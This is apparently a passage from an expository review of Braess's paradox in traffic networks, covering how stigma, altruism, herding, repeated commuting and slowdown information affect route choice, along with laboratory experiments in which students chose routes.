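A fading penalty produces two possible outcomes only if it starts above 25 minutes, or the first drivers will take the shortcut anyway, and ends below 5, or some drivers will go on avoiding it. If it starts at P minutes and fades to zero in a straight line, the tipping point is at s = (P − 25)/(P − 20), which is three quarters for P = 40 and about 94% for P = 100. A higher P makes the good outcome harder to upset but never rules out the bad one, because under this formula the penalty is zero when everyone takes the shortcut.

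Economists have long known of such pairs of outcomes from work on social customs. Akerlof (1978), in *A theory of social custom, of which unemployment may be one consequence*, found that models of custom generally have more than one equilibrium. A custom that is disadvantageous to the individual can persist indefinitely if he would lose his reputation by breaking it. His example is the custom of paying a fair wage, which he used to explain involuntary unemployment because the wage is too high for everybody to find work. Staying off the shortcut would be another custom of this type. Each driver's trip takes 25 minutes longer than it would if he took the shortcut while the others avoided it. Unlike Akerlof's fair wage, this custom leaves everyone better off than they would be without it.

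### Where the esteem comes from

The formula 30(1 − s) is an assumption about how disapproval behaves. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) derives the strength of disapproval from what a person's behaviour reveals about him. Applied to the shortcut, their model assumes that drivers differ in how considerate they are, which onlookers can't see directly but can estimate from the route. Since less considerate drivers are more likely to take the shortcut, taking it lowers onlookers' estimate of a driver and avoiding it raises that estimate. The penalty p is then proportional to the gap between the average considerateness of drivers who avoid the shortcut and that of drivers who take it.

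When almost everybody avoids the shortcut, the few who take it stand out as the worst people, which Bénabou and Tirole call stigma. When almost everybody takes it, the few who avoid it gain honour because they stand out as the best. A driver who takes the shortcut then gives up that honour, so the penalty may remain even when the shortcut becomes common.

How p changes in between depends on how considerateness is distributed. If it is spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, the gap between the two averages is always half the range, so p is constant, which is one justification for the fixed penalty. If most people are near the middle, which Bénabou and Tirole consider the most natural case, p is large at both extremes and smallest where both choices are common, because there others can infer least about a driver from his route.

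Two outcomes are still possible in this case. Suppose that p is 30 minutes when nobody or everybody takes the shortcut, and falls linearly to 10 minutes when half of the drivers do. If fewer than a quarter of the drivers take the shortcut, its use dies out as before. If more than a quarter do, its use spreads, but only to about 58% of the drivers, where avoiding the shortcut brings enough honour to make up for the longer trip. The average travel time is then about 69 minutes, compared with 80 minutes when the stigma fades to nothing.

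Everybody ends up on the shortcut only if p falls from more than 25 minutes to less than 5. Leaving aside any concern for the delay itself, this requires the least considerate driver in this model to be more than five times as far below the average as the most considerate driver is above it. A town of mostly decent people with a few exceptionally selfish ones would fit, but a town with a few exceptionally considerate people would not, because each of them would gain honour by staying on the old route.

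Bénabou and Tirole describe a test of their framework by Besley, Jensen and Persson, who studied local tax evasion in Britain from 1980 to 2009. Evasion rose from about 3% to about 15% after the government introduced an unpopular poll tax in 1990. The government dropped the tax in 1993, but evasion fell slowly and was still above its old level in 2009. Places where evasion had jumped most also took longest to recover. This supports the idea that norms weaken when people see others break them, but it is not evidence of a tipping point, because the old norm was slowly coming back.

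### Esteem that passes from one driver to another

In this account, onlookers judge each driver relative to the others, and their average opinion of all drivers stays the same whatever anyone does. When the shortcut drivers lose esteem, the other drivers therefore gain the same total amount.

Measuring esteem from the average changes the conclusion about a mild penalty. With p = 10, 3,000 drivers take the shortcut and 1,000 take the old routes. Each shortcut driver loses 2.5 minutes' worth of esteem relative to the average, and each of the others gains 7.5. The shortcut drivers therefore bear 70 + 2.5 = 72.5 minutes, and the others bear 80 − 7.5 = 72.5. A toll with refunds gives exactly the same result, except that here the drivers who avoid the shortcut gain esteem instead of money. With p = 5, everyone takes the shortcut, so nobody gains or loses esteem relative to anyone else, and everyone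 bears 80 minutes instead of 85.

So whether a mild penalty hurts depends on whether drivers who behave well gain what the others lose. Bénabou and Tirole treat an even exchange as a benchmark, which follows if people value each unit of esteem equally, however much they already have. They cite a field experiment by Butera and others in which people lost more from being thought badly of than they gained from being thought well of, so the total effect was negative. If drivers respond the same way, the true burden of a mild penalty lies between the two calculations.

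If the reputational penalty only transfers esteem from some drivers to others, a planner should reduce the toll to account for it. Bénabou and Tirole's rule is to charge the external delay minus the reputational penalty. In the example, the toll and the penalty should add up to 22.5 minutes, so a town where the penalty for taking the shortcut is already equivalent to 10 minutes should set the toll at 12.5. Charging the full 22.5 would bring the total to 32.5 and push drivers off the shortcut even though total travel time is lower when they use it.

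The rule assumes that the toll leaves the penalty unchanged, but it may not. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), showed that payments and fines can reduce the reputational value of good behaviour. Once avoiding the shortcut also saves money, a driver who avoids it may just be thrifty, so onlookers learn less about him. They cite Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, where fining parents for collecting their children late led to more late pickups. Suppose that p is 20 minutes and the town adds a toll worth 5 minutes. If the toll halves the penalty, the two total only 15 minutes. The number of drivers on the shortcut then doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, and the average trip lengthens from 65 minutes to 67.5.

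### Drivers who simply follow the crowd

A driver who follows a norm to protect his reputation weighs the disapproval he would face against the time he would save by breaking it. This can look like copying, but a driver who copies does what others do without weighing anything. Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, studied copying in Braess's network. In their model, some drivers take the quickest route, and the rest, the herders, take the most popular one. The model does not include reputation.

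In the 4,000-driver example, suppose that 2,400 drivers are herders. They may all end up on the old route through A, because that is where most drivers are. The other 1,600 take the shortcut, which is always the quickest route. All 4,000 now use the link from Start to A, which takes 40 minutes. The herders need 85 minutes, and the drivers on the shortcut need 56, less than the average at the system optimum. The overall average is 73.4 minutes, compared with 80 in a town without herders. But the herders would need only 73 minutes if they split evenly between the two old routes, as people avoiding the shortcut out of scruple would.

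The herders will stay on an old route only if they make up at least half of the drivers. Vyas and colleagues put the minimum at one third, but this conflicts with their own definition. If 40% of drivers took the route through A and 60% took the shortcut, the shortcut would be the most popular route, and the herders would switch to it.

Herding seldom makes the new road worth building. Vyas and colleagues compared the best outcome with the shortcut to the outcome without it. Under their condition, the shortcut in the 4,000-driver example helps only if more than about 93% of drivers are herders and something leads them onto it. Everyone's trip then takes 80 minutes. Without the shortcut, nearly all drivers would take the same old route, and the average trip would take more than 80 minutes.

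Herding also can't keep the shortcut empty, because the drivers who look for the quickest route always take it. A stigma can keep it empty, since it changes what those drivers count as a cost.

### Being seen, remembered and treated differently

All of these results take the size of the penalty p as given. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) multiply the value of a good reputation by a visibility factor, which covers the chance that others observe an act, the number of people who hear of it, and how long the record lasts. For most car journeys all three are small. Someone may recognise a car in a village, but on a city street the other drivers are usually strangers who will probably never see it again.

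If drivers are rarely seen taking the shortcut, being seen must damage their reputation a lot to deter them. Suppose acquaintances notice one shortcut trip in ten, and an average penalty equivalent to 25 minutes of travel is needed to keep the shortcut empty. Being noticed must then bring a loss of esteem equivalent to 250 minutes. Evidence on voting suggests that visibility matters even for a mild civic duty. Patricia Funk, whose work Bénabou and Tirole describe, studied the introduction of postal voting in Switzerland. Postal voting was easier but hid who had voted, and turnout fell in small communities, where neighbours would previously have noticed who stayed away.

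A long-lasting penalty to a driver's reputation is good at preventing a first offence but nearly useless against a habit, unless people think worse of him the more often he offends. Suppose that people think worse of a driver for 100 days after he takes the shortcut, and that he minds this as much as 15 seconds of extra travel a day. His first trip then carries a penalty of 25 minutes, enough to deter him. But once he has a bad name, taking the shortcut again the next day extends it by only a day, which adds 15 seconds to the penalty.

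The driver must also care about the consequences of losing esteem. Bénabou and Tirole mention the pleasure of being well thought of and its practical benefits, since people choose friends, partners, leaders and employees partly by reputation. They add that a person may also judge himself. A driver who would think less of himself for taking the shortcut bears a penalty even if nobody else sees or remembers the choice.

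Asking drivers about such motives is unlikely to settle how strong they are. The 2006 paper reports an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson. People ranked environmental performance near the top of what they wanted in a car and social status near the bottom, but they gave nearly the reverse order when asked what their neighbours wanted.

Commuters make the same trip every day, so other drivers can respond to what they do. *Daily Commuting* (Berliant, 2023) models this as a repeated game. Suppose that the 4,000 drivers agree to stay off the shortcut and to go back to it for good if anyone breaks the agreement. A driver who breaks it saves 25 minutes that day, then loses 15 minutes on every later day. A driver will therefore keep to the agreement if he values each day at least 62.5% as much as the day before. Almost any commuter would, so the agreement can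 hold without a toll or closure.

The agreement depends on what drivers can learn about each other's past choices. Berliant applied two known theorems about repeated games with countless players. If almost all commuters can observe the past choices of almost any other commuter, and they are patient enough, efficient traffic patterns can last. If nobody can observe anyone else's past choices, the only equilibria are repetitions of a single-day equilibrium, which here means 80 minutes every day. Someone has to see the car on the shortcut, because it delays each of the other drivers by only about half a second, too little to notice from travel times.

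Even with full information, a lasting agreement is only one possibility. The theorem that allows it also allows many worse patterns, including everyone taking the shortcut every day. Another problem with the threat is that punishing one driver adds 15 minutes a day to the trips of all 4,000. A loss of reputation is better in this respect because it falls only on the offender. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) mentions a 2025 result by Geffner and others that efficient routing can also last when drivers respond to a planner's breaches as well as to each other's.

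Berliant looked for signs of such behaviour in St. Louis, where the authorities closed a major commuter highway on 2 January 2008. In the three months before the closure, evening rush-hour speeds fell on one stretch of the highway. Cooperation in a repeated game tends to collapse when players know the game will end soon, so we would expect a slowdown if commuters had been cooperating. Autumn traffic or preparations for the closure could also explain it, and speeds alone can't show whether drivers were watching each other.

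In *Using Reputation Instead of Tolls in Repeated Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information*, Hu, Huang and Karakostas (2013) model the network operator's credibility with drivers rather than the drivers' standing with each other. Drivers rely on the operator to tell them how busy the roads are, and he uses this information instead of tolls to steer them. In the 4,000-driver example, an operator could empty the shortcut by announcing that it takes 70 minutes. The first driver who tried it anyway would find that it takes 40, and the operator would have a harder time steering drivers the next day.

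## Theory: drivers who count the delay they cause others

A reputational penalty works only if people see a driver's route and disapprove of it. A considerate driver might avoid the shortcut even when nobody is watching, because he knows that he delays the people behind him. The usual model of such altruism has one parameter, the altruism weight r. A driver's perceived cost is his travel time plus r times the external delay along his route, which is the delay he causes others. At r = 0 he is selfish, and at r = 1 he counts a minute of other people's time the same as a minute of his own.

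Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, trace this weighting to a 1997 suggestion by the economist John Ledyard. They don't expect it to describe real people accurately, but they note in its favour that it resembles Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology. Under that rule, an animal helps a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the animal's own loss.

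With countless drivers, the delay each one causes is too small to measure, so it is unclear how anyone could care about it. Chen and colleagues start with a finite number of drivers and let the number grow while each takes up proportionally less road. The rate at which extra traffic adds to total travel time remains in the limit. They compare this to a person who asks what would happen if everyone acted as he does, instead of concluding that his own car makes no difference.

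### The 4,000 drivers with an altruism weight

When S drivers take the shortcut, each congestible link takes 20 + S/200 minutes. Its travel time is proportional to its traffic, so the external delay on it is also 20 + S/200 minutes. The 45-minute links cause no external delay. Taking the shortcut replaces a 45-minute link with a second congestible one, which counts as (1 + r)(20 + S/200) minutes. Drivers leave the shortcut until the two are equal, so the number who remain is

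S = 9,000/(1 + r) − 4,000.

| Altruism weight r | Drivers on the shortcut | Minutes via the shortcut | Minutes on an old route | Average minutes | Equivalent penalty p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 3,200 | 72 | 81 | 73.8 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 15 |
| 3/4 | 1,143 | 51.4 | 70.7 | 65.2 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 22.5 |

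Giving others' delay a weight r of up to 1/8 changes nothing, because the last driver onto the shortcut saves 5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 40, which counts as at most 5 minutes at that weight. Travel times fall quickly as r rises above 1/8. At r = 1/2, drivers save an average of 12.5 minutes, compared with 15.3 at the system optimum.

The last column gives the reputational penalty that would produce the same traffic. A stigma of the right size could therefore work as well as altruism here, but its size need not depend on the harm a driver causes, whereas the cost an altruist counts falls when there is less traffic. With 2,000 drivers, for example, all of them take the shortcut and each congestible link takes 20 minutes. Even a driver with r = 1 counts the extra link as 40 minutes, less than 45, so he stays on the shortcut, and that choice is best for everyone. A fixed stigma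 of 35 minutes or more would keep all 2,000 off the shortcut and lengthen their trips from 40 minutes to 55.

Altruism therefore matches the harm a driver causes more closely than disapproval does, but it requires the driver to know more. He has to know how many cars share the link and how much each one slows the traffic, both of which are hard to judge while driving. He can avoid disapproval just by knowing what his neighbours frown on.

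Concern for others may also be a burden itself. At every weight from 1/8 to 1, the perceived cost of a trip is 90 minutes, compared with 80 for selfish drivers. Chen and colleagues measure the price of anarchy by actual travel time only, so it excludes this burden.

### A limit on the loss for any network

Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, proved that if every driver has an altruism weight of at least β, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β. With a weight of one half, total travel time is at most twice the minimum possible. The bound holds for networks of any shape, with any number of starts and destinations, however steep the cost functions are.

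The theorem's one condition, which Chen and Kempe call semi-convexity, is that each additional driver on a link adds at least as much to the total time spent there as the previous driver did. Straight-line travel-time functions meet it, as do all polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. A link whose travel time jumps from 1 hour to 2 and then stays at 2 does not, because the drivers who cause the jump add far more than those who come later. On such a link, an altruist's perceived cost could fall as traffic grew.

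The journal version by Chen and colleagues has a short proof for drivers who all have the same weight r. It uses a mixture of the two quantities from the earlier sections:

mixture = (1 − r) · potential + r · total travel time.

An additional driver raises the potential by his own travel time, and the total by that time plus the delay he causes others. He therefore raises the mixture by exactly his perceived cost, so drivers with weight r collectively minimise the mixture, just as selfish drivers minimise the potential.

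The potential is never negative and never more than the total travel time, so the mixture lies between r times the total and the whole total. This gives

r · (total at equilibrium) ≤ mixture at equilibrium ≤ mixture at the optimum ≤ total at the optimum.

Dividing by r gives the limit of 1/r.

For particular kinds of cost function the loss is much smaller. With straight lines, Chen and Kempe's limit is 4/(3 + 2r − r²), and some networks reach it. The 4,000-driver example reaches it at r = 1/8, where the drivers care just too little to leave the shortcut. With polynomials of degree k, the highest price of anarchy is

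1 / (1 + rk − k · ((1 + rk)/(1 + k))^(1 + 1/k)).

| Altruism weight r | Straight lines | Fourth powers | Polynomials of any degree | 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.24 | 1.63 | 2.60 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth column corrects an error by Chen and colleagues, who wrote that the limit for polynomials approaches 1/r as the degree grows. Milchtaich (2021) showed in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* that it approaches 1/(r(1 − ln r)), which is far lower when r is small. Losses close to 1/r are possible with other cost functions, for example on a link that takes no time until almost every driver is on it and then slows sharply. With fourth powers, the usual choice for roads, a weight of one quarter already reduces the worst case from 2.15 to 1.37.

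### Raising the weight on one network

The price of anarchy describes the worst network for each weight, and the worst network can change as the weight changes. A town's planners would want to know whether trips on their own network could get slower if everybody became more considerate. Milchtaich proved that they cannot if there are countless drivers who share the same weight and each additional driver adds more to a link's total time than the one before. Raising the shared weight then either leaves traffic unchanged or lowers total travel time.

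The mixture explains why. The table compares three ways of spreading the 4,000 drivers, in thousands of minutes.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Potential | Total travel time | Equal mixture (r = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 160 | 320 | 240 |
| 2,000 | 180 | 270 | 225 |
| 500 | 208.1 | 258.8 | 233.4 |

Selfish drivers settle on the top row, which has the lowest potential. Fully altruistic drivers settle on the bottom row, which has the lowest total, and drivers with r = 1/2 settle in the middle. Raising r shifts weight from the potential to the total, so it never moves drivers to a spread with a higher total. They would choose such a spread at the higher r only if its potential were low enough to make up for its higher total. But the potential counts for even more at the lower r, so they would already have been using that spread.

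### Why whole drivers can get stuck

The argument assumes that traffic always reaches the lowest possible value of the mixture. With infinitely many drivers it does, because the mixture is shaped like a bowl, so if no small shift of traffic lowers it, no larger shift does either. With a finite number of drivers, each of whom must take a single route, traffic can stop at a pattern that no driver can improve alone but two could improve together.

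Milchtaich gives an example with two drivers and four links. Each driver uses either link L alone or any two of links M, N and O. When t drivers use a link, it takes each of them t + 9 minutes on L, t + 2.5 on M, and 2t + 1 on N or O. Total travel time is lowest, at 15 minutes, when both drivers use M, one with N and the other with O. Selfish drivers always end up choosing these routes.

Now suppose that one driver is on L, which takes 10 minutes, and the other is on N and O, which take 6, for a total of 16. The driver on L could save 1.5 minutes by switching to M and N, but he would delay the other driver on N by 2. A selfish driver switches. The other driver then moves from N to M, and they reach the optimum. A driver who counts at least three quarters of the delay stays on L, because his switch alone would raise the total to 16.5, so the two drivers never reach the optimum.

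With finitely many drivers and straight-line cost functions, the worst-case price of anarchy rises with altruism. Ioannis Caragiannis and others found in 2010 that it equals (5 + 4r)/(2 + r), where r is the degree of altruism, so it grows from 2.5 for selfish drivers (r = 0) to 3 for fully altruistic ones (r = 1). Chen and colleagues explain that an altruist has more reasons to stay on his current route, so more traffic patterns are stable, including bad ones.

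The problem arises more because each driver must take a single route than because there are few players. Milchtaich also studied players who can split their traffic among routes, as a trucking firm can. With straight-line cost functions, more altruism never raises these players' total travel time, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 + r) + 1/2.

Some networks are also safe for whole drivers, including Braess's network of four junctions and five links. If the shortcut is one-way, as in the 4,000-driver example, a higher common weight cannot raise total travel time, whatever the number of drivers. If a second link runs in the opposite direction, a higher weight can raise it. Suppose two drivers travel from Start to End and every link takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If one goes through A and the other through B, each needs 2 minutes. If one goes from A to B and the other from B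 to A, each needs 3, although they never share a link. If one of them then skipped the shortcut, he would join the other on the other's last link. He would still need 3 minutes, but the other driver would need 4. A selfish driver would not mind this change, and the other could then switch too, after which both would need 2 minutes. A driver with any concern for the other would refuse to make the first change.

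### When only some drivers are altruists

The safe results so far assume that every driver gives the same weight to the delay they cause others, but real populations mix people who care a lot with people who don't care at all. In the 4,000-driver example, a mixture does no harm. A fully altruistic driver avoids the shortcut whenever more than 500 others use it, and selfish drivers always take it. If 500 of the 4,000 are fully altruistic, the average trip falls from 80 minutes to 75.9, whereas it would stay at 80 if every driver had the same average weight of 1/8.

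Chen and Kempe extended their theorem to drivers with different weights on parallel roads from one start to one destination. The price of anarchy is then at most 1 divided by the average weight, however the weights are distributed. For a given average, the more detailed limit from Chen and colleagues is lowest when all drivers have the same weight and highest when some are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. On Braess's network, though, a mix of fully altruistic and selfish drivers can do better than drivers who all have the same weight, as in the example with 500 altruists.

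A 2007 result by Vincenzo Bonifaci and others implies that, for networks in general, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily high with any fixed share of selfish drivers, even if all the others are fully altruistic. The result compares mixed traffic with the optimum, though, so it doesn't show whether drivers face less delay with some altruists than with none.

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) measures how altruistic drivers affect total travel time with a "perversity index", which is the total with some altruists divided by the total if everyone were selfish, for the worst network of a given type. Brown had in mind driverless cars, which a designer could program to be altruistic while human commuters stay selfish.

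His worst case needs only three roads side by side. Suppose that 2,000 of the 4,000 drivers are altruists and 2,000 are selfish.

- The scenic road always takes 2 hours.
- The main road takes 1 hour with 2,000 drivers on it, and proportionally less with fewer.
- The side road always takes 1 hour, but altruists may not use it.

If the altruists were selfish too, they would take the main road, the other 2,000 drivers would take the side road, and everyone would need 1 hour. But an altruist on a main road with 2,000 drivers counts his own 1 hour plus the 1 hour of delay he causes others, so the 2-hour scenic road looks just as good to him. If all the altruists take the scenic road, the selfish drivers all move to the main road. The altruists then need 2 hours, the selfish drivers still need 1, and the average travel time rises by half.

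The altruists gave up their places on the main road to people who would have been equally well off elsewhere. Some drivers in this example are indifferent between roads, but the harm can occur even when no driver is indifferent. If the scenic road takes 119 minutes and the side road 61, no driver is indifferent, and the average travel time still rises from 61 minutes to 89.5.

Brown proved that on a series-parallel network with straight-line cost functions, the presence of altruists can multiply total travel time by at most 1.5. Selfish drivers on such a network are never worse off for having altruists around, so any harm falls on the altruists. With straight-line costs, the delay a driver causes others on a route is at most equal to the route's travel time. An altruist counts both, so his perceived cost is at most twice the travel time on any route open to him, and his own trip can take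 at most twice as long as it would if everyone were selfish. If a share a of drivers are altruists, total travel time is therefore at most 1 + a times what it would be if everyone were selfish. A separate argument, which shows that a small group of selfish drivers can do little damage, gives a limit of 2 − a. The two limits are equal at a = ½, where both are 1.5.

For polynomials of degree d, the worst factor is 1 + d/2, or 3 for fourth powers, again when altruists make up half the traffic. These figures exceed the price of anarchy for selfish drivers, which is 4/3 for straight lines and 2.15 for fourth powers. Brown's title calls partial altruism worse than selfishness in this sense. The two worst cases occur on different networks, so the comparison does not mean that a particular town would be better off without its altruists.

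The harm in the three-road example depends on the side road being closed to the altruists. If it were open to them, they would take it instead of the scenic road, because it takes an hour and delays nobody. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, later proved that on series-parallel networks where every driver may use every route, turning selfish drivers into full altruists never raises total travel time.

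The theorem also assumes that no turns are banned. One of Hill and Brown's counterexamples is series-parallel on the map, but drivers may not combine its two slow roads, so they have the same routes as in Braess's network, plus a bypass. The last section's example with 9,000 drivers has these routes too. In it, half of the drivers took a long bypass to avoid a penalty for city streets, and average travel time rose by a quarter. If that half are full altruists instead and the bypass takes just under 135 minutes, they do the same harm, because they count an old route as 135 minutes, including the delay they cause others. If they could combine the two slow roads, their trip would take only 90 minutes and delay no one.

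Together, the two papers suggest that altruists do harm when their only considerate route is very long. The 2024 guarantee will seldom apply in a city, because street maps are rarely series-parallel and one-way streets, banned turns and lorry restrictions limit the routes. It also does not cover populations with several intermediate weights, which Hill and Brown leave for later work.

### Telling drivers how much each route is slowed

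Planners cannot easily make drivers altruistic, but they may be able to produce the traffic that altruistic drivers would by choosing what information to provide. *Providing slowdown information to improve selfish routing* (Brown, 2022) models drivers who dislike being slowed down as well as arriving late. A sign or app tells them how much longer each route takes now than when it is empty. A driver who puts a weight k on this slowdown, and 1 − k on the travel time itself, judges a route by its travel time minus k times its empty-road time. This makes roads that are slow even when empty look better compared with roads that are slow because of traffic.

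On links with straight-line cost functions, this driver chooses exactly as an altruist with weight r = k/(1 − k) would, without needing to know or care about the delay he causes. In the 4,000-driver example, k = 1/3 makes a 45-minute link count as 30 minutes. Drivers then leave the shortcut until the congestible links also take 30 minutes, which leaves 2,000 drivers on it, the same number as at r = 1/2. At k = 1/2 the traffic reaches the system optimum. Above that, too few drivers take the shortcut, and from k = 5/9 nobody does.

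Because the two models match, slowdown information has the same weaknesses as altruism. When drivers differ in how much they mind slowdowns, a signal of any strength raises total travel time on some networks. On parallel roads where travel time is a linear function of traffic, a signal cannot raise total travel time if it gives slowdowns at most half their full weight, so that no driver acts like an altruist with r above 1.

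A planner who knows more about the drivers can do better, but may have to misstate the slowdowns. Brown considered parallel roads that all carry traffic, with travel times that rise in a straight line as traffic grows, and drivers whose natural weights on slowdowns lie between a low value and a high one. He found that the best signal multiplies the true slowdown by 1/(low + high). If the weights lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the planner should overstate every slowdown by two thirds, which limits the loss to about 4% above the optimum. The calculation assumes that drivers keep responding to the signs, although those who compared them with their own trips would notice the exaggeration. Brown also assumes that drivers dislike slowdowns, and the paper does not measure how many do or how strongly.

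## Laboratory experiments on route choice

The theory so far assumes that people settle into the user equilibrium, even when it leaves all of them worse off. Economists and psychologists have tested this by paying students to choose routes through Braess's network on a computer. Most groups moved close to that equilibrium within a few dozen rounds. The experiments offer little evidence on reputation, because the participants stayed anonymous.

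### How an experiment works

In a typical session, 18 students sit in separate cubicles. In each round, every student picks a route without knowing the others' choices, then sees how many people took each route and what the trips cost. The group plays 40 or 60 rounds, then the same number again with the shortcut added or removed.

Participants in these experiments do not drive. They start each round with a fixed number of points, lose some as the cost of the trip, and exchange what is left for money. The experimenters often pay for only a few rounds, drawn at random at the end, so any round may count.

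*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) used a small version of the 4,000-driver example. Each of the two congestible links costs a player 10 points per person on it, each of the two slow links costs a fixed 210 points, and the shortcut is free. At equilibrium without the shortcut, 9 of the 18 players take each route and everyone pays 90 + 210 = 300 points. At equilibrium with it, all 18 take the shortcut and pay 180 + 180 = 360 points each, since a player who went back alone to an old route would pay 390. The shortcut raises each player's cost by 20%, compared with 23% for the 4,000 drivers.

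Players started each round with 420 points, so they earned 120 at the first equilibrium and 60 at the second. Earnings fell by half although the cost of the trip rose by only a fifth. Most of these experiments magnify the loss in this way so that participants have a strong reason to notice it.

### The move to the worse equilibrium

In their first experiment, Rapoport and colleagues ran six groups of 18 American students. Three groups played 40 rounds without the shortcut and then 40 with it, and the other three did the reverse. Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game*, report that the order made no difference. Without the shortcut, about 9 players took each route. When the shortcut was available, more and more players took it, and by round 40 every player in all six groups did.

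*Replicating Human Interaction in Braess Paradox* (Dal Forno and Merlone, 2013) gives counts for every round, and the averages in the table are calculated from them. The players were 37 business students in Turin, who took part for extra course credit. On each original route, one link took 28 minutes and the other took up to 24, depending on traffic. After ten rounds, a one-minute shortcut opened. The trip should take about 40 minutes without the shortcut and 49 with it.

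| Round after opening | Students on the shortcut | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 40.7 |
| 2 | 22 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 28 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 30 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 34 | 47.4 |
| 6 | 34 | 47.4 |
| 7 | 36 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 47.5 |

In the first round the shortcut barely slowed the group, and the 14 students who tried it needed only 34 minutes. Their success drew in the others, and by the fifth round the shortcut took 47 minutes.

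The number of players matters as the theory predicts. Under the formula for Braess's network, the shortcut in the 18-player experiment does harm only with between 14 and 42 players. In a 2006 experiment in Hong Kong, which Aoki and colleagues also describe, Rapoport, Mak and Zwick kept the same links and tested groups of 10, 20 and 40. In theory, the shortcut lowers each player's cost from 260 to 200 with 10 players and raises it from 310 to 400 with 20. All twelve groups of 20 that played with the shortcut open converged on it, though they could have doubled their earnings by splitting evenly between the old routes.

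Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan. All eight groups first played 40 rounds without the shortcut. The experimenters then described the shortcut and asked each participant which network he or she would rather play next, and 83 chose the one with the shortcut. The groups played 40 rounds on that network, and every participant earned less than before. When the experimenters asked again, only 10 still preferred having the shortcut. The groups returned to the network without it, and their earnings recovered.

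The participants therefore learned that the shortcut harmed them, and nearly all would have voted to close it, but they kept taking it while it was open. A vote would apply to everyone, but a participant who avoids the shortcut alone loses 30 points while saving each of the other 17 players 10 points. That benefit to others is far more visible than any that one driver among 4,000 can provide.

A few participants did avoid the shortcut. Aoki and colleagues gave players 400 points a round, and players should have had 40 left at the equilibrium with the shortcut. The control groups averaged 46.5. If one player in each group had stayed on an old route in every round, the average would have been 47.8. Another pair of groups, in which one participant consistently avoided the shortcut, averaged 59.4. One such player raises a group's average by only about 8 points, so others must have avoided it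 at times.

The experiment also tested whether people stick with a failing project that they chose or paid for. The experimenters told some groups that their votes had introduced the shortcut, and collected money from others towards building it. Nine of the ten participants who still wanted the shortcut at the end came from groups that had paid. Responsibility for the vote made no difference on its own, perhaps because 18 people shared it.

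Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2007), in *Network Architecture and Traffic Flows*, compared Braess's network with the Pigou–Knight–Downs network, in which widening a road attracts traffic until nobody saves any time. Participants changed routes after the road improvements on both networks. On the Pigou–Knight–Downs network, their earnings rose at first, but the extra traffic then eliminated the gain. On Braess's network, changing routes reduced their earnings, as predicted. Total traffic came close to equilibrium on both networks, with small systematic deviations that a simple model of learning from past payoffs could reproduce.

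### Choosing link by link

In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) tested whether traffic settles differently when drivers can change route on the way, as real drivers can. Ten groups of 18 students played 50 rounds on a network of 12 links and eight routes. The network was not Braess's, and no road opened or closed. In five groups, players committed to a whole route at the start. In the other five, they chose one link at a time and learned after each move how many players had reached each junction.

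At the equilibrium, every player pays 100 points and the group pays 1,800, only 1.5% above the minimum of 1,774. More than three billion assignments of players to routes produce this equilibrium, and the participants could not discuss which to use. Even so, the average number of players on each route was close to the equilibrium prediction from early on, whether players chose whole routes or single links.

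Players changed routes often, which the averages do not show. Those who committed to a route at the start of each round switched an average of 28.5 times over the 50 rounds, and those who chose link by link switched 24.4 times. Around 40% were still changing routes from round to round at the end. Because a link's total cost rises faster than its traffic, crowded rounds add more cost than quiet rounds save. The groups paid about 13% more than at equilibrium when they committed at the start, and about 11% more when they chose link by link. On this network, unsteady choices added several times as much cost as selfish ones did.

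Longer practice does not stop the fluctuations. *A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll* (Hartman, 2009) describes an experiment by Selten and others in which 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. In theory, 12 of them would take the main road. The average came very close to that, but the number kept fluctuating to the end. People who often switched roads earned less than those who rarely did.

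In the link-by-link groups, players reacted to the number of others at their junction, but the overall pattern of traffic stayed the same. This was probably because the only uncertainty was what the other players would do, which everyone had seen in earlier rounds. Information received during the trip may do harm on other networks. Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, built a network on which theory predicts that such information raises travel costs, and found this effect in 11 of their 12 groups of 12 people.

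### What participants see of each other

Seeing other people's choices could help a group escape the bad equilibrium, because players could avoid the shortcut when others do. It could also speed up the move to the shortcut by showing how well its users are doing. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, tested the effect of seeing others' choices on a network made of two copies of Braess's network that share a start and destination. The links in one copy clog twice as quickly as those in the other, and each copy has a free shortcut.

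Without the shortcuts, the 18 players split 3, 3, 6 and 6 over the four routes in equilibrium, and each pays 190 points. With the shortcuts, 6 players take one and 12 take the other, and each pays 240. Players started each round with 290 points, so the shortcuts cut equilibrium earnings from 100 points to 50.

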